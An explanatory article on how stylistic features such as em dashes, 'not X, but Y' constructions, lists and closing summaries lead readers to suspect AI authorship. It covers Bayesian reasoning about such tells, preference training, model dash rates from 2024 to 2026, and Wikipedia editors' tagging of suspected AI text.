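# How Stylistic Signs of AI Writing Affect Readers' Trust

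## How writing style could change what a reader believes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write in a style that many readers think they can recognise. The supposed signs include em dashes, bulleted lists, certain frequently used words and a closing summary. People now use these models to draft or polish posts, essays, reviews and encyclopedia articles, often without saying so. A reader who wonders where a text came from may therefore have only its style to judge by. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have begun to study whether readers guess correctly and whether their guesses change what they believe.

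An invented paragraph will serve as a specimen:

> Walking after dinner isn't just exercise — it's an investment in your future self. Even ten minutes can lower blood sugar, aid digestion and support restful sleep. Not only is it simple, but it is also free. Ultimately, every journey to better health begins with a single step.

A suspicious reader who notices a dash, a "not only" and a short moral at the end of a health column might decide within seconds that ChatGPT wrote it, that the named author couldn't be bothered, and that the claim about blood sugar may be made up. Each of these inferences can be wrong. Health columnists wrote like this long before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Someone who let a model do the phrasing may have checked the facts carefully. And whether ten minutes of walking lowers blood sugar doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence.

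### From a feature to a belief

Style can change belief by this route only if a reader notices a feature, infers from it that AI wrote the text, and then lowers either their opinion of the author or their confidence in the claim. Different kinds of study provide evidence about each step, and the steps need to be described carefully because everyday speech doesn't separate them.

A *tell* is a surface feature that readers take as a sign of AI authorship, whether or not it is one. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected the reasons that Wikipedia editors and 74 students in Vermont gave for thinking a text was AI-generated. The students named the em dash, the construction "Not only X, but Y" and an "overly formal" tone, among many other features. The researchers deliberately left open whether any of these judgments were right. They also describe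 the judgments as part of an old pattern. People have always drawn conclusions about speakers from the form of their speech, and those conclusions, accurate or not, affect how much they trust the speaker.

*Suspicion* is a reader's own belief, formed without anyone telling them, that AI wrote or helped to write a text. *Disclosure* means telling them, by a label or a statement. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reviews on Amazon, where books carry no such label, makes the same distinction. It matters because researchers have mostly tested the effect on trust by manipulating labels or beliefs about authorship, as Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*. Researchers who use labels tell readers that AI was involved and measure how they respond, so they don't test whether a text's style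 would lead readers to suspect it. If labelled texts lose trust, we can't draw conclusions about em dashes unless an em dash makes readers about as sure as a label does.

*Detection accuracy* is the share of texts whose origin a reader identifies correctly. When half the texts are AI-written, guessing yields 50%. A *false positive* is a human-written text that a reader judges to be AI-written. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many false positives a reader makes. On an even mix, a reader who labels every text human and a reader who labels every text AI both score 50%, but the first makes no false positives and the second misjudges every human-written text. Untrained readers typically score near chance in controlled studies, which limits how often their suspicions are correct but not how often they suspect a text is AI-written.

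Questionnaires tend to blur two final outcomes, credence and trust in the author. *Credence* is how probable a reader thinks it is that a claim is true. *Trust in the author* is the reader's view of the writer's competence, honesty and goodwill. *There is not one public* (2026), a study of how Americans see scientists, measured roughly these qualities under the names competence, integrity and goodwill. Joos and colleagues asked whether the author of a LinkedIn post knew the topic, had thought about readers and seemed "honest and genuine", then added an item on whether the post itself was trustworthy. Only that last item was close to a question about the content. The systematic review *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (2026) covers 47 studies of news attributed to AI and reports the outcomes separately. Of these studies, 28 had a usable result on credibility and only 15 had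 one on trust. Most of the results on either outcome were null or depended on conditions.

### How much a tell should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update that a consistent reader would make. In odds form it reads:

odds of AI authorship after seeing the feature = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the feature in an AI text divided by the probability of finding it in a human text. It measures the feature's *diagnostic value*. A ratio of 1 means the feature is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence for a human author.

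Forensic linguists use the same rule when they compare an anonymous text with a suspect's known writing. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) describes the ratio as similarity divided by typicality. A casual reader is likely to neglect typicality, which here means how common a feature is in human writing. Someone who has seen hundreds of chatbot answers full of dashes has a fair idea of how often chatbots use them, but has probably never counted the dashes in a newspaper written by people.

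Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.30 probability that AI wrote a post, which is odds of 3 to 7. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The reader then notices a feature that occurs in 60% of AI texts and 20% of human texts, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 9 to 7, a probability of 0.56, so the reader now thinks AI authorship is slightly more likely than not.

A reader's initial belief matters as much as the stylistic feature. With the same ratio of 3, a reader who starts at a probability of 0.05 ends at 0.14, and one who starts at 0.70 ends at 0.88. Two people can therefore see the same dash and reasonably disagree about whether AI wrote the text.

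Now suppose that developers train the habit out of their models, so that the feature occurs in only 5% of AI texts while people go on using it in 20% of theirs. The ratio falls to 0.25. A reader who starts with a 0.30 probability that a text is AI-written should now lower it to about 0.10 after seeing the feature. A reader who still treats the feature as a sign of AI will systematically mistake human writing for AI writing. Finding out whether this has happened to any real feature, such as the em dash, requires counting how often it appears in current AI and human texts.

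Readers rarely rely on just one tell, and the specimen paragraph has several. If three features each had a ratio of 3 and were independent, the reader could multiply the ratios to get 27, and the probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.92. But Ghatpande and colleagues stress that multiplying is legitimate only when the pieces of evidence are independent; otherwise the analyst needs a method that accounts for their correlation. Features of style often occur together. A person who learned to write from marketing copy may well use the dash, the "not only" and the uplifting last line together, so the second and third features would add much less evidence than the first.

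Suppose a reader assumes that claims of this sort are true 70% of the time in AI text and 80% of the time in human text. Before seeing the feature, the reader puts the probability of AI authorship at 0.30, so their credence in the claim is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.77. Seeing the feature raises the probability of AI authorship to 0.56, which lowers their credence to 0.74.

| Invented example | Probability of AI authorship | Credence in the claim |
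|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the feature | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Feature seen; 60% of AI texts have it | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Feature seen; 5% of AI texts have it | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A tell that nearly doubles the probability of AI authorship lowers the reader's credence in the claim by only about three percentage points. The fall in credence equals the rise in the probability of AI authorship multiplied by the gap in reliability, here about 0.26 times 0.10. Even proof that AI wrote the post would lower credence only to 0.70. For the tell to lower credence by 20 points, the reader would have to assume a reliability gap of 76 points, with claims true 80% of the time when they come from people and 4% of the time when they come from AI. Anyone who stops believing a text because of its punctuation is either assuming a gap about that large or not reasoning in this way.

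Some people treat a bad source as worse than no source. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) had participants rate how convincing a claim was, from 0 to 10, without naming its source, and then rate it again after learning who had made it. A claim about cough remedies, for example, might come from a clinical nurse specialist or from a drug addict. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. In a repeat with new participants, the changes were +2.23 and −1.73. In one standard Bayesian model, an unreliable source is like a coin flip, so its claims should not change belief. The participants' ratings were closer to another model, in which people may take a distrusted source's claim as evidence for the opposite. A reader who felt that way about chatbots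 would have the large gap that the arithmetic requires.

An author's expertise had less effect on credibility in a study with longer material. In *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility*, Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues (2026) gave all their German-speaking participants the same text on preparing for natural disasters and varied only the description of its author. Participants rated the expertise of an author with an academic career at 5.97 out of 7, and that of an author with only a personal interest at 3.51. Their ratings of the text's credibility differed far less, at 4.85 and 4.47. In a second study, a similar gap in perceived expertise produced no detectable difference in credibility. In a third, academic credentials again raised credibility, but personal experience did not. The most likely explanation for the contrast with Collins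 and colleagues is that their participants saw only a single sentence and a one-line description of the speaker, so they had little besides the speaker to judge. Neither experiment involved an AI source, so neither shows how readers treat one.

Collins and colleagues also found that a claim can change how people view its source. Participants thought better of a source after hearing it make an expected claim. An unexpected claim lowered their view of the source in the first experiment, but the repeat was inconclusive. A reader may therefore notice a claim that seems wrong and only then look for signs of AI writing, such as dashes.

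### When the reader already knows

All of this assumes that the reader doesn't know the source. The trust penalty may depend on that uncertainty. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes earlier work in which readers marked down AI-written content when they believed that some of what they were reading came from AI and some did not. Uncertainty also affected what readers paid attention to in *LLM or Human?* (2026), an experiment with research abstracts. Participants who were unsure of the authorship shifted their attention from the scientific merit to signs of AI, such as the word "delve". Disclosure raised their trust, perhaps because they stopped looking for those signs.

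Chatbot users already know that a model wrote the text, and so do *raters*, the people a company pays or asks to compare, score or check model outputs. A tell therefore can't make AI authorship seem more likely to them, but it may still affect them as a sign of low effort or poor quality.

Readers do hold low effort against AI text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers complained of laziness or missing human effort in 103 comments, and the complaint grew harsher as the stated share of AI writing rose. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 people one of two very short stories, both written by Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers who saw a human author's name estimated an average writing time of 148 minutes, compared with 6 minutes among those who saw Claude's name. Yet the two groups rated the story similarly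 (4.72 against 4.52 out of 7, a difference that chance could easily produce). Among readers who saw Claude's name, those who imagined more work enjoyed the story more (a correlation of 0.37). That could mean that perceived effort adds to enjoyment, or that people assume a story they like took longer to write. Because the label produced the difference in perceived effort, the experiment leaves open whether a stylistic tell would make a known AI text seem lazier still.

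Readers may also take these stylistic signs as evidence of poor quality. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from fields including journalism, linguistics and computing what makes a text "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI output. Their answers included repetition, formulaic templates and wordiness. These are faults in anyone's writing, and the researchers note that human writing can read as slop too. Three professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and short answers. They often highlighted the same passages in the articles, but agreed hardly better than chance on which texts were slop overall.

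### How raters' judgments reach the model

Raters' reactions to style affect more than the answers they rate, because companies use their choices for *preference training*, which adjusts a model towards the answers that raters prefer. Lambert (2025) describes the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and use these to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer raters would prefer. Finally, they have the original model generate many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

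The reward model gives each answer a single score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted probability that a rater prefers an answer with score a to one with score b is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 0.50, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The formula has no term for truth. If raters tend to pick answers with tidy headings, the model gives such answers higher scores, whether or not the raters could explain their preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that comparisons are judgments, not ground truth, and that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely a matter of style, but he doesn't consider style superficial, because the form of an answer affects how well people take it in.

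Reward models also reproduce their raters' preferences imperfectly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models on questions with known answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". An older model favoured long-winded answers, while several newer ones, whose makers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Developers now get many of their comparisons from other AI models instead of people, but Lambert reports that the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

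Preference training thus connects the two kinds of reader. Raters who know that a model wrote an answer may simply find a phrase pleasant or tiresome, but their ratings help determine how often the next model uses it. That frequency is the numerator of the likelihood ratio for anyone who later sees the phrase in an unsigned post and wonders whether a model wrote it.

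## The em dash as a supposed sign of AI writing, 2024 to 2026

An em dash is the long dash that writers use to mark a break in thought or set off an aside. ChatGPT used it so often that in May 2025 Prospect's *Only chatbots use em dashes—or do they?* described it as a byword for bland AI-generated text. Many people online decided that humans don't use dashes at all, which the journalist Nitsuh Abebe called a "weird consensus" in a New York Times Magazine column excerpted in Language Hat's *ChatGPT and the Em Dash*. Posters on tech forums called the dash a "GPT-ism", and others called it the "ChatGPT hyphen", although a hyphen is a shorter mark. According to *AI embraces the em dash*, a forum post about the column, Abebe's explanation is that the models learned from publications with heavier punctuation than ChatGPT's users use, so the dash looks like an anachronism to a young reader.

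The belief that em dashes are a sign of AI writing was accurate for some chatbots but not others. *Em Dashes, Hyphens and Spotting AI Writing* (Plagiarism Today, June 2025) reported a test in which six chatbots wrote an article from the same prompt. ChatGPT used 8 em dashes in 573 words, Microsoft's Copilot 8 in 466, and DeepSeek 9 in 555. Claude used 2 in 948 words, and the chatbots from Google and Meta used none. One article per chatbot is a tiny sample, but anyone who took a lack of em dashes as proof of a human author would have been wrong about two of the six.

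ChatGPT's users also complained that it kept using dashes after they had told it to stop. On 14 November 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced a fix on X, calling it a "small-but-happy win". He wrote that if users ruled out em dashes in their custom instructions, ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI confirmed the change on Threads. According to Digital Trends, the rule worked reliably only in the settings, and a request typed into the chat might still fail. Users who never changed their settings still got the model's default style. Those who wanted to hide that their text came from ChatGPT could now remove the best-known sign of it with a one-line instruction.

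On 17 May 2026, Nike posted on X about the tennis player Jannik Sinner's six consecutive titles, ending: "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) describes many social media users accusing the company of using AI. One viral post called the dash a "GPT AI-ism", according to Creative Bloq's *How the em dash got caught in the crossfire*. Neither account gives any evidence of who or what wrote the line. Going by these accounts, the dash made some readers suspicious and lost Nike some goodwill, but neither mentions anyone doubting what the post said about Sinner's titles.

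### Why models used so many dashes

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation. It traces models' frequent use of em dashes to Markdown, a way of formatting plain text with ordinary characters, such as a hyphen before each list item or a row of hyphens between sections. GitHub and Reddit adopted Markdown, and text from such sites makes up a good part of models' training data. Freeburg proposes that models learn from this text to put some kind of dash wherever one unit of meaning ends and another begins. In this account, when users ask for plain prose, the headings and bullets disappear, but the em dash stays because it is also legitimate punctuation. Later training, including preference training, then strengthens or suppresses the habit. Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash is not part of Markdown's syntax, so the proposed link depends on the general role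 of dashes as boundaries.

To test this, Freeburg had twelve models from five companies write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to write flowing prose without Markdown. The instruction eliminated Markdown from eleven models' essays and nearly eliminated it from the twelfth's. Its effect on em dashes varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words to 9.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 9.1 to 0.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5 to none. Meta's two Llama models used none under either condition. Freeburg then ran four of the models again and added a third condition, a ban on em dashes.

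| Em dashes per 1,000 words | No restriction | No Markdown | No Markdown, no em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | none |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | none |

Freeburg takes the persistence of dashes in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 as support for the hypothesis, reasoning that the models did not treat the dash as formatting and so did not apply an instruction about formatting to it. But dashes would also persist if they had nothing to do with Markdown. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is arguably better evidence of a link, since an instruction that never mentioned dashes removed nearly all of them, although the request for "flowing prose" could have done that by itself. Freeburg concedes that the account is hard to falsify, because it can explain heavy dash use by saying that later training amplified the habit and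 light use by saying that later training suppressed it. A fair test would need a model trained on very little Markdown, for instance on books or transcripts of speech, and no suitable one was available.

Freeburg also compared a small Llama model before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw version produced 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, and the finished version produced none. Freeburg interprets those four dashes as a latent tendency, but they amount to only about 0.5 per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 3.2 in eight published essays by human writers. If this model is typical, raw training leaves a model using fewer dashes than an essayist does, and the surplus in GPT-4.1 must have come later. However, this is only one small model, from a family in which later training removed the dashes. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the raw versions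 of their models, which would settle the question.

The rival explanations mostly concern which human prose the models imitated. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, whose argument Freeburg discusses, points to digitised books from the nineteenth century, when dashes were most common. Mustafa Ocal, who researches AI-text detection at Florida International University, told Drucker that engineers score sources of training text by quality, and that the celebrated authors and journalists who score highest use dashes constantly. A third possibility is that the raters in preference training reward prose that sounds educated. Freeburg objects that instructions suppress other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, more easily than em dashes, but the experiment counted only em dashes and Markdown features, so it can't support that objection.

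Training text alone can't explain the differences between companies, which trained on roughly similar material but produced models ranging from no dashes to more than ten per 1,000 words. The most likely reason is decisions made later in training. Freeburg cites a 2024 post in which Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had adjusted the frequency of dashes in response to users' preferences, which would make the habit partly a product decision. That would also explain how quickly the habit could disappear. Freeburg had already measured a drop from 10.6 dashes per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1 to 1.4 in GPT-5.4 when Ocal said in June 2026 that the default behaviour hadn't changed much because the training data hadn't.

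### How the rates changed

Em dash rates in AI writing continued to fall. In September 2026, *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 web articles that people had written before ChatGPT with articles on the same topics by nine models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes at a rate 88% below the human rate, while Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as people did. Later that month Graphite, the company behind the study, added Claude Opus 5.5, comparing articles on 9,974 matched topics. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new model used 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words, or about one in 67,000 words, down 99% from Opus 5's rate of 2.92 per 1,000.

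Graphite is a digital marketing agency, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and it chose the human articles used as the baseline. But counting dashes requires little judgment, and Graphite has published its articles so anyone can recount them. A more serious limitation is that Graphite used one fixed prompt for every model, and the prompt didn't include instructions to imitate a person or avoid known signs of AI writing.

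Whether a model's use of em dashes looks high depends on which human writing it is compared with. Freeburg's eight essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 dashes per 1,000 words. Graphite's human articles must average about 3, since Opus 5 roughly matched them. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found far fewer on ordinary webpages, about 0.6 per 1,000 words in early 2023. GPT-5.4, at 1.4, therefore used more than twice as many dashes as the average webpage but fewer than half as many as the average essay. That rate would be weak evidence of AI writing on a webpage and weak evidence against it in an essay. The Economist's July 2026 study, whose method Gruber (2026) quotes, used the magazine's own articles as the baseline and asked four chatbots to write versions of them from summaries. This design holds topic and genre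 steady, but it measures distance from one magazine's house style.

Astra and Opus 5.5 fall below all of these averages. If the alternative to a human author is unedited text from either model, a dash now makes a human author more likely, as in the earlier invented example. But readers seldom know which model might have written a post, and plenty of text from older models is still in circulation.

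In Pew's study, Bestvater and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In July 2026 it flagged 10% of all pages, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Among these newer pages, em dashes stayed near 0.5 per 1,000 words until the end of 2024, then climbed to 1.1 by early 2026. If people kept to 0.5 and AI wrote a third of the pages, the AI pages would need about 2.4 dashes per 1,000 words to produce the new average, which is well within the range Freeburg measured. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, found a steeper rise in 1,276 essays from leading Substack newsletters, from about one dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in 2026. So the em dash was becoming more common on the web just as the newest models were using it less. Bestvater and colleagues caution that a dash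 alone doesn't show that AI wrote a particular page.

### Saying what a thing is not

Other habits became more common as the dash declined. Druck counted phrases such as "rather than", "not just" and "not simply", which define a thing partly by what it isn't, and found them 12 times as often in Astra's articles as in human ones. Opus 5.5 used 2,548 words, phrases and patterns at least twice as often as people did, only slightly fewer than Opus 5's 2,666. About 65% of the tells in the study were each specific to one family of models, so a reader who has learned ChatGPT's habits may miss Claude's.

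Research papers show the same change. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that "rather than" was seven times as frequent in computational linguistics papers in 2026 as in 2019 (0.99 against 0.13 per 1,000 words). They also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, used the phrase in all 400 of its papers. When it revised them in response to a critical review, it used "rather than" less often but "X, not Y" constructions more often. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that suppressing one phrase would probably shift the same habit to another phrase.

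How often models write "not X, but Y" compared with people depends on genre, at least for the three Claude models tested in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026). Epanorthosis is the classical term for correcting oneself for effect. Boggia counted "not X, but Y" and similar forms in texts by the models and in human texts of seven genres. The models used them more than twice as often as people did in speeches (33.5 against 14.9 per 10,000 words), but far less often in informal answers to questions (1.3 against 8.2). The other five genres showed no significant difference. The samples were small, and Boggia notes that neither significant result would survive a strict correction for running seven tests. The human speeches were also at least a century old, so some of the gap in that genre may reflect a change in human taste.

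Counting the phrase doesn't show whether it was needed. *Not X, but When* (2026) reports that models writing in Mandarin used the equivalent construction more densely than people did, and that 53% of the models' uses were optional, meaning that nothing in the context gave a reason to reject the alternative. The figure for people was 33%, but it was based on only 33 examples.

The causes are no better established than those of the dash. Boggia suspects that they include promotional text on the web and raters who like emphatic phrasing, but calls the argument inferential. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that human raters were somewhat more likely to choose an answer containing "rather than". But when they followed one openly documented model through its training stages, preference training did not make the phrase more common.

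Nike's line about Sinner has this construction as well as a dash. Pew found that "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled on webpages between 2023 and 2026, so the accusers might have done better to point to the wording, though that too would have been a guess. Boggia found the wider family of constructions 26.4 times per 10,000 words in promotional text written by models, but had no human advertising for comparison. Without a rate for human advertising, nobody can say how much the phrase should raise the probability that AI wrote an advertisement.

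### What readers make of the mark

There is little direct evidence on how readers respond to em dashes. In *The "ChatGPT Hyphen"*, Zhu (2025) surveyed 18 people at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, who rated how machine-like they found eight sentences from the Merriam-Webster dictionary with correctly used em dashes. Half of the science and engineering students judged the text machine-like, and none of the humanities students did. Zhu calls these pilot trends without statistical significance. Because every sentence had an em dash, the survey also can't show whether people were reacting to the dash or to the rest of the sentence. The Vermont students who listed the em dash among their reasons for suspecting AI knew of the belief, but their answers don't show how strongly it influences them when they read.

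A better test, though a very small one, exists for the phrase "rather than". Zamaraeva and colleagues gave two doctoral students, who didn't know the hypotheses, short passages from research papers and asked whether a person or a model had written each. Both students suspected AI more often when a passage contained the phrase. In papers from 2019, before ChatGPT existed, one student wrongly suspected 41% of the passages with the phrase and 21% of those without it, and the other wrongly suspected 24% and 11%. Neither could tell passages written by GPT models from the 2019 passages better than chance.

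The false positives on record for the em dash are anecdotes. In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, Miranda (2026), who learned to use the mark from a writing manual, describes a year of people saying his posts sound like AI. In Dead Language Society's *Leave the em-dash alone*, the writer reports now replacing dashes with semicolons or full stops, even where a dash seems better, for fear of the same remark. If enough people do this, human use of the mark will fall too, and the dash may lose its newly gained value as a sign of a human author.

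### How long a tell lasts

Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, studied this kind of avoidance experimentally. Each participant edited a news article to make it read more convincingly as human work and less like a model's output. The next participant then edited that version with the same goal, but was asked to imagine that the model had already learned from the earlier edits. Changes that had made the text seem human in one round were therefore no longer supposed to count in the next.

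No chain of participants ran out of ideas within the planned number of rounds. People kept making changes they thought made the text seem more human. The reasons they gave showed no steady trend from round to round. Vocabulary became steadily less varied, sentence complexity hardly changed, and errors increased slightly in the early rounds. Mezeklieva had expected that people trying to set themselves apart might invent new expressions, as groups with their own slang do. The participants simplified the text instead, perhaps because they had no way to agree on new expressions.

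The editors judged whether their own changes worked, so the experiment measured their confidence and not whether other readers would have been convinced. It also assumed that the model would catch up after every round. Real models catch up only when their developers update them, and Druck told Franzen that he suspects developers of deliberately targeting the best-known tells. If he is right, tells would become less useful as they became better known. Mezeklieva cites research showing that the use of "delve" declined after people began to name it as a sign of ChatGPT, while the use of "significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but fewer people had noticed, kept rising. The em dash followed the same pattern as "delve". It became notorious in 2025, and by September 2026 two leading models used it less than people did. Readers learn about tells from existing text and other readers' complaints,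 so the tells they know tend to be those of older models.

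## What Wikipedia editors, students and book buyers take as signs of AI

Wikipedia editors put a warning banner on articles they believe AI wrote, and often add a reason. Book buyers sometimes make the same accusation in reviews. Nobody asks these readers to look for AI, so their comments show which features people cite when they suspect it unprompted. But the comments cover only texts that somebody suspected, so they can't show how often readers see the same features without suspecting AI.

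### The reasons Wikipedia editors give

Morgenstern and colleagues collected every such banner, or tag, that editors placed on English Wikipedia between October 2024 and September 2026. Of the 11,882 tags, 6,046 came with a reason, nearly all of them from December 2025 onwards. Three researchers labelled the features mentioned in each reason, and the team then sorted the 472 labels into a handful of categories.

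| Category | What the editor points to | Most frequent label, with its share of all reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Textual features | Wording, punctuation, grammar or layout | Vocabulary typical of language models, 24.3% |
| Content | Claims and sources, such as invented references | Superficial analysis, 16.0% |
| Author | The account's history or conduct | A pattern of AI use by that user, 21.7% |
| Vibes | An impression, or an appeal to what everyone knows | "etc", 34.0% |
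| External resources | A list of signs, a noticeboard or an AI detector | The list of signs, 40.4% |

Most reasons received several labels, so the shares overlap. The "etc" label covers reasons that leave a list unfinished, as when an editor names two features and assumes that colleagues know the rest. More than a fifth of the reasons cited the same user's earlier actions, which are unrelated to the style of the page.

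A volunteer clean-up group maintains the list of signs, a Wikipedia advice page on AI writing. The page's editors warn that people write this way too, and that the signs are only hints of deeper problems such as false claims. Editors add features that taggers mention to the list, and later taggers learn them from it. Of the 797 editors who placed tags, 66 had also edited the list.

Over time the reasons became shorter and less informative. In December 2025 about 80% of them cited a textual feature. By September 2026 fewer than 20% did, and over 80% cited an external resource. At first this resource was the list of signs, but from July it was usually a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up, and most reasons that cited the noticeboard contained nothing else. The editors may still have been judging by style, but they usually didn't write down what they had noticed.

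Editors still kept finding new signs. Morgenstern and colleagues measured this with Heaps' law, V = KN^β, where N is the total number of times editors used a label, V is the number of different labels, and K and β are fitted to the data. If editors had run out of new signs, β would be near 0. It was 0.59, so the number of different labels grew by about 50% each time N doubled. Most of the new labels were rare, though. Editors used 212 of the 467 labels only once, and these made up about 1% of all uses.

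Three editors placed about 70% of the tags. When the researchers excluded those three, they found that the other editors had also moved towards bare links, but later. Links alone made up 47% of the other editors' reasons in September, whereas they had reached 53% across all editors in July. The shares in the table include the three editors' tags, so they may reflect the habits of a few very active people more than those of Wikipedia editors in general.

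### Too neutral or too enthusiastic

Morgenstern and colleagues also analysed 74 questionnaires from at least 44 high-school and undergraduate students in Vermont, surveying some groups both before and after a workshop. Over 90% of respondents thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something, but they disagreed about how. Some found AI writing "flowery" and others "bland", while some took mistakes as a sign of AI and others took their absence as one. One student attributed both extremely formal grammar and grammatical errors to AI.

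They agreed most about two signs, the em dash and neutrality. They described AI writing as "super neutral", with "no emotion" and a "refusal to commit to an opinion". Wikipedia editors, by contrast, flagged text as "too enthusiastic", and a promotional tone accounted for 13.2% of the reasons they gave.

Morgenstern and colleagues argue that both groups were reacting to text that didn't suit its context. They call this *pragmatic infelicity*, drawing on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who described how a grammatical sentence can fail because it doesn't suit the occasion. A balanced answer seems cold between friends, who expect each other to care, but readers want balance from an encyclopedia and find enthusiasm wrong there. The respondents' wording supports this argument, since they often wrote "too" or "overly", which implies a sense of the right amount. One student found dashes "kinda out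 of place" in an informal conversation.

A simpler explanation is that the two groups see different AI text. A chatbot may well give a balanced answer to a question about a friendship but write a glowing article about a small town. According to Wikipedia's advice page, models tend towards advertising language even when users ask for an encyclopedic style. Each group's description could then be quite accurate for the AI writing it sees. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling one group that a passage is a message and another that the same passage is an encyclopedia entry.

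The questionnaire may also have prompted the students' answers. One question showed a conversation about ghosting, or cutting off contact without explanation, in which one person gave a measured defence of it, using two em dashes, and the other replied "this feels very chatgpt". Students asked to explain that remark would naturally mention neutrality and dashes, and the researchers' list of cues includes their answers.

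Grammatical mistakes better support the mismatch view, because readers in different settings draw opposite conclusions from them. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025) gave 35 doctors and humanities scholars in Germany pairs of essays, one by a medical student and one by ChatGPT. The readers tended to take spelling and grammar errors as signs of a human writer. So did many of the 76 participants, mostly university teachers and students, who judged research abstracts for Velasquez and Teston (2026) in *It's Giving AI*. But book buyers on Amazon have cited bad grammar as evidence of AI, probably because they expect a publisher to have corrected mistakes, whereas teachers expect students to make them.

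### Lists and closing summaries

Readers associate chatbots with lists in which each item starts with a bold word or phrase, followed by a colon and a short explanation. *How to Spot AI Writing, According to Wikipedia*, a blog post from the company Beutler Ink, describes the pattern as "Term: Definition of that term" and criticizes models for using such formatting where a sentence would do.

Wikipedia editors rarely named lists, bold type or dashes as signs of AI. Morgenstern and colleagues recorded labels such as "overuse of lists" and "unnecessary bolding", but no label for lists, bold type or dashes was among the 25 most common, so each applied to at most 1.4% of the reasons editors gave. These figures are probably too low, since an editor who only linked to the advice page could have had any of its signs in mind.

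Markdown did better, at 5.1%, and the advice page includes it among the most common signs in new AI text as of October 2026. Wikipedia uses a different markup, so when someone pastes in a chatbot's answer, the asterisks meant to produce bold type stay visible. These asterisks are much stronger evidence of AI than a list is, because people who write directly for Wikipedia often have reason to use lists but hardly ever Markdown.

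Wikipedia's guidance also treats closing summaries as a sign of AI writing. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* mentions sections that end with "In summary", "In conclusion" or "Overall". An earlier list, *AI catchphrases* by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, explains that such endings work well in school essays, but a Wikipedia article normally summarises only in its introduction. In one example, an account of how nurses train as scientists ends by repeating the stages of training and adding that they prepare nurses for research. This fits the mismatch view, but a person who learned to write at school could easily make the same mistake.

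The advice page also describes a related ending, in which a final section opens with a sentence such as "Despite its success, the town faces challenges" and closes with vague optimism or speculation about future projects. The page stresses that the sign is the rigid formula, since any article may mention challenges. In a 2024 example, an Indian neighbourhood faces typical urban problems but "continues to thrive". The structure seems to have outlasted the phrase, because a July 2026 draft about Spanish fashion lacks the "despite" sentence but still ends with future challenges and optimism about technology.

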